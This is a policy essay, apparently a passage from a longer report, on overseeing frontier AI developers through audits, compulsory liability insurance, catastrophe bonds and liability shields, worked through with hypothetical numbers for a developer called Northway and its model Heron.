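By November 2026, outside scrutiny of American developers was mostly voluntary. METR's team had access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with its four assessors. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its designation criteria aren't due for another year. An IVO's first yearly report can't come until 12 months after its designation. AB 1405's registry is due by 1 January 2029, and from that day an unregistered auditor can't offer or carry out the audits the law covers.

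The AI Responsibility Accord doesn't name any auditors or set a timetable for hiring them. Its signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, so the companies under audit would write the standards for their own audits. Those meetings also carry an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

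The accord suggests only that turning its terms into law may make sense "over time". On 4 October Trump also announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due around the start of February 2027, well before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. California's registry will open about a year after those audits begin, and it won't cover the Illinois auditors unless they also check compliance with California law.

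## Liability and insurance as a check on auditors

An auditor that wrongly passes Heron could lose its licence, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants whoever judges the risk to lose money when the judgement is wrong. He proposes in AI Frontiers that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. Insurers would then judge the risk, a job that other proposals give to licensed auditors.

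An insurer could hire the same specialists as an auditor, or commission an evaluation from an independent firm. That firm would answer to the insurer, which loses money if the evaluation misses something, whereas Northway might prefer a lenient report. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims. Weil thinks officials could do this without an expert view of which models are safe. That seems too optimistic, because to choose a sensible minimum or judge an insurer's reserves, they would need at least a rough idea of how large and how likely the losses are.

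### What a premium can show

Suppose Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The fair premium, which just covers the expected loss, is $1 million a year. Real premiums are higher because insurers also have running costs and must keep capital ready for claims. An insurer that underestimates the risk tenfold would charge $100,000 and lose an average of $900,000 a year, while one that overestimates it tenfold would ask for $10 million and lose Northway's business to a competitor.

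A premium can therefore put a price on danger, which an audit fee does not. If a rival's model has a 1 in 200 chance of causing the same loss, its fair premium is $5 million. Anyone who saw both premiums could tell which model insurers considered more dangerous. The rival would also have a reason to improve, since a safeguard that halved its risk would save it $2.5 million a year. Its engineers could look for the cheapest way to do this, as long as they could convince the insurer that it worked.

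Weil expects insurers to write annual policies that cover a developer's whole business instead of a single model. A new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more where the risk was unclear, so a secretive developer could lower its premium by giving them access. He points out that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses.

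Northway could still shop around. If five insurers make honest estimates that vary around $1 million with a standard deviation of $300,000, the lowest will typically be about $650,000. The insurer that wins the business therefore tends to be the one that most underestimated the risk, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that established insurers seem to have learned to allow for this by charging more for uncertain risks.

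An insurer that charges too little eventually bears the loss itself, unlike a lenient auditor, but when disasters are rare that may take many years. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges $100,000 a year, a tenth of the fair premium, has a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, the premiums look like profit. Trout notes that underwriters, the staff who decide which risks to accept, can gain by writing more business now and leaving the consequences to their successors. Capital rules limit this temptation. The EU, for example, requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence. That standard is designed around losses that come once in 200 years, so a 1 in 1,000 disaster could still fall outside it.

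### What the insurer has to see

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. Whether it does so depends on how much the developer could have paid without insurance, and on how much the insurer can see of what the developer does.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines a party as "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it is legally liable for. A company with $100 million has no more to lose from a $1 billion disaster than from a $100 million one, so it takes too little care. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve the incentive to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful a party is, and to weaken it if they can't.

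Suppose a monitor costs Northway $600,000 a year to run and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The monitor is worth having because it reduces the expected loss by $1 million a year, which is more than it costs.

| Northway's position | What the monitor saves Northway each year | Does it pay to run the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, can pay $1 billion | $1 million | Yes |
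| No insurance, has only $100 million | $100,000 | No |
| Full insurance, insurer can check the monitor | $1 million, through a lower premium | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | Nothing | No |

An insurer therefore needs the same deep access as an auditor and may have more trouble getting it. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, policyholders resist sharing internal data because they fear that insurers will use it against them in a claim dispute. If an insurer could refuse to pay because the monitor was off, Northway would have a reason to hide that from the insurer, even though it might have admitted it to an auditor.

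Insurers also can't learn much about an AI system from outside. Companies that rate cybersecurity can scan a client's systems for open ports and signs of malware, but a scan of a public chatbot doesn't reveal what data an AI agent can reach, which of its actions need a person's approval, or what happens when it makes a bad decision.

### Losses too large to insure

Suppose Heron also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm from this is $10 million a year, ten times as much as from the smaller disaster. But if Northway's policy pays no more than $1 billion, the larger disaster adds only $100,000 to the fair annual premium. The premium is then $1.1 million, while the total expected harm is $11 million a year.

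Even if Northway could pay another $9 billion itself, it and its insurer would together bear only $1 million of the $10 million in expected harm from the larger disaster. A $2 million-a-year safeguard against that disaster alone would be worthwhile for society, but neither company would have a financial reason to pay for it. The premium therefore reflects the risk of the largest disasters least accurately.

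Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. Based on 2025 finances, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a liability of that size and that smaller AI start-ups probably could not. OpenAI was somewhere in between. Some of the start-ups have grown enormously since then, but no company could pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Weil cites.

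Weil accepts this limit. For the most extreme risks, he writes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt too. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that many precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both insurable and uninsurable losses. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since a containment failure could also lead to much greater harm. However, a developer would spend only as much on containment as the insurable losses justified.

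Several proposals try to bring the larger losses back into the price:

- **Damages for near misses.** Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer nearly causes a catastrophe. If Heron had one near miss every 200 years on average, damages of $2 billion each time would cost Northway an expected $10 million a year, the full expected harm from the larger disaster. The court would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had come and how bad it would have been.
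- **Shared liability.** Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators all contribute after a serious accident at any one reactor. If six AI developers could each pay $10 billion, a similar rule would put $60 billion behind a claim and give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds whose buyers put up money in advance, receive regular payments and can lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Buyers who accepted an extra $30 million a year on a $1 billion bond would presumably think the yearly chance of losing it all was below 3%. They couldn't be judgment proof, because the money would already be there.
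- **A public insurer.** Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest disasters and charge developers a fee for each training run. The fee could reflect losses that no private company could pay. But he recommends basing it on effective compute, so officials would again be setting a number from a proxy.

In his later article, Trout favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. He wants a single specialized insurer to provide it, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Such an insurer would see incidents at every developer it covered, but it would have no rival to undercut or expose its prices. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

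### What fire insurers had

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the fire-safety tester that insurers originally funded. He argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. In his view, funding UL through manufacturers' fees still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want strict testing. By contrast, many victims of an AI-enabled attack would never have bought anything from the developer.

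The early fire insurers also had many fires to learn from. Suppose UL approved a bad fitting that doubled a building's yearly chance of a fire from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Across 100,000 buildings, insurers would see about 200 fires in a year instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 20 or 30. If six AI developers each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the chance of no disaster in 20 years would be 89%. If the risk were twice as high, that chance would still be 79%, so two decades without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the testing was good.

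Insurers lack the kind of loss record for AI that lets them roughly estimate the cost of a warehouse fire, as the think tank CSIS explains in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Its examples of losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an error by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

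Fires in different cities are also mostly independent, whereas a fault in one widely used model can harm many businesses at once. If 10,000 buildings each have a 1% yearly chance of a fire, an insurer can expect about 100 fires a year and will almost never see more than 130. Now suppose 10,000 businesses use Heron, which has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that harms them all. The insurer's average is still 100 claims a year, but it will have none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining year. It therefore needs far more capital to cover the same average loss.

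### The insurance market in 2026

So far, most insurers have avoided the role that Weil wants them to take. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from standard business policies. The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could leave a business without cover merely because the plaintiff alleged that it used AI. Some insurers may never use their exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

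An exclusion is a much cruder signal than a premium, because careful and reckless businesses both lose their cover and can't regain it by becoming safer. CSIS worries mainly that companies will avoid AI if they can't insure it. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider the fears exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

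Leading AI developers also have little insurance cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which would cover less than a third of a $1 billion loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive doesn't provide an independent assessment of the risk, because the developer owns it. Trout would not let developers use captives to meet an insurance requirement.

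A few specialist insurers tie cover to an audit. AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million each if their AI agents pass an audit against a standard called AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. The voice AI company ElevenLabs is one customer. AIUC's arrangement is the closest thing yet to Weil's proposal, and it suits everyday products. If an insurer had 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of a claim each year, it would see about 20 claims a year and could soon correct a lax standard. But a $50 million limit would cover only 5% of the losses from a $1 billion catastrophe.

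AIUC has a commercial interest in persuading people that insurance makes AI safer, and its staff have written much of the case for it. It also helps fund AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit institute for AI auditing, according to Fortune (2026). Still, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article by authors from AIUC, concedes that insurers can't effectively reward safety without good risk models for frontier AI, which don't yet exist.

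Armilla AI, another specialist, is a managing general agent, a firm that prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers who provide the capital. The people who judge the risk may therefore not be the ones who pay for a mistake, although insurance was supposed to ensure that they were.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing in Lawfare, think insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. In a study of cyber insurance, which CSIS summarizes, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced them unevenly. Insurers also paid clients' ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

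CSIS replies that cyber insurers had no way to verify what clients told them, and that AI insurers could do better with shared incident records and licensed auditors. Fathom, which promotes licensed auditors, funded the CSIS report. Shared records have wider support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff, who want regulators to require standardized reporting.

### Should certified developers get legal protection?

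Insurers care about a developer's safety only if the developer is liable for harm. Some advocates of private auditing would reduce that liability for developers who pass an audit, as an early version of California's SB 813 would have done. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents "legal clarity" as one of the rewards that would lead developers to volunteer for audits.

Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, goes furthest. A court would presume that a certified developer was not liable for harms in the category the auditor had checked. To overcome this presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer committed intentional misconduct, told the auditor a material lie, or hid a serious risk it discovered later. Northway could lose its protection if it knew its monitor was off and concealed this, but might keep it if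 it had carelessly failed to notice. Connecticut's pilot, which starts in July 2027 with up to five licensed auditors, gives a certificate only some weight as evidence.

Weil objects that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the certificate. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) similarly argues in favour of liability that it grows automatically with the risk and leaves developers to find the most cost-effective precautions.

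The strength of this objection depends on how well liability works without a shield. Suppose Heron causes $10 million of expected harm a year. Northway can take two precautions, each costing $800,000 a year. The first reduces the harm by $4 million and is enough to earn a certificate. The second reduces it by $3 million but isn't part of the standard.

| | No shield | Full shield for certified developers |
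|---|---|---|
| Victims recover all their losses | Northway takes both precautions; $3 million of harm remains | It takes only the first; $6 million remains |
| Victims recover a tenth of their losses | It takes neither; $10 million remains | It takes only the first; $6 million remains |

When courts work well, the shield doubles the remaining harm. When victims can rarely prove their case, liability gives Northway too little reason to take either precaution, and the shield at least gets it to take one. The case for shields is therefore strongest where lawsuits would fail anyway, but protection is also worth less to a developer there. In the second row, Northway gains only $200,000 a year by getting certified, so it would not seek certification if the audit cost more than that.

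A full shield would also undermine insurance. If Northway can't be liable for a harm, its insurer will never pay for it and has no reason to investigate it. Northway's premium would fall once it had its certificate, even if Heron were as dangerous as before.

CSIS defends licensed auditors against Weil by pointing out that insurers who rely on their work still have their own money at risk, but this is true only for harms the liability shield doesn't cover. CSIS also notes that the Ohio and Connecticut measures bar auditors' staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they audit. Even with these rules, auditors would still want to keep their clients. A certificate that counts as evidence, as in Connecticut, is a safer reward than Ohio's presumption because a court can still examine the quality of the audit.
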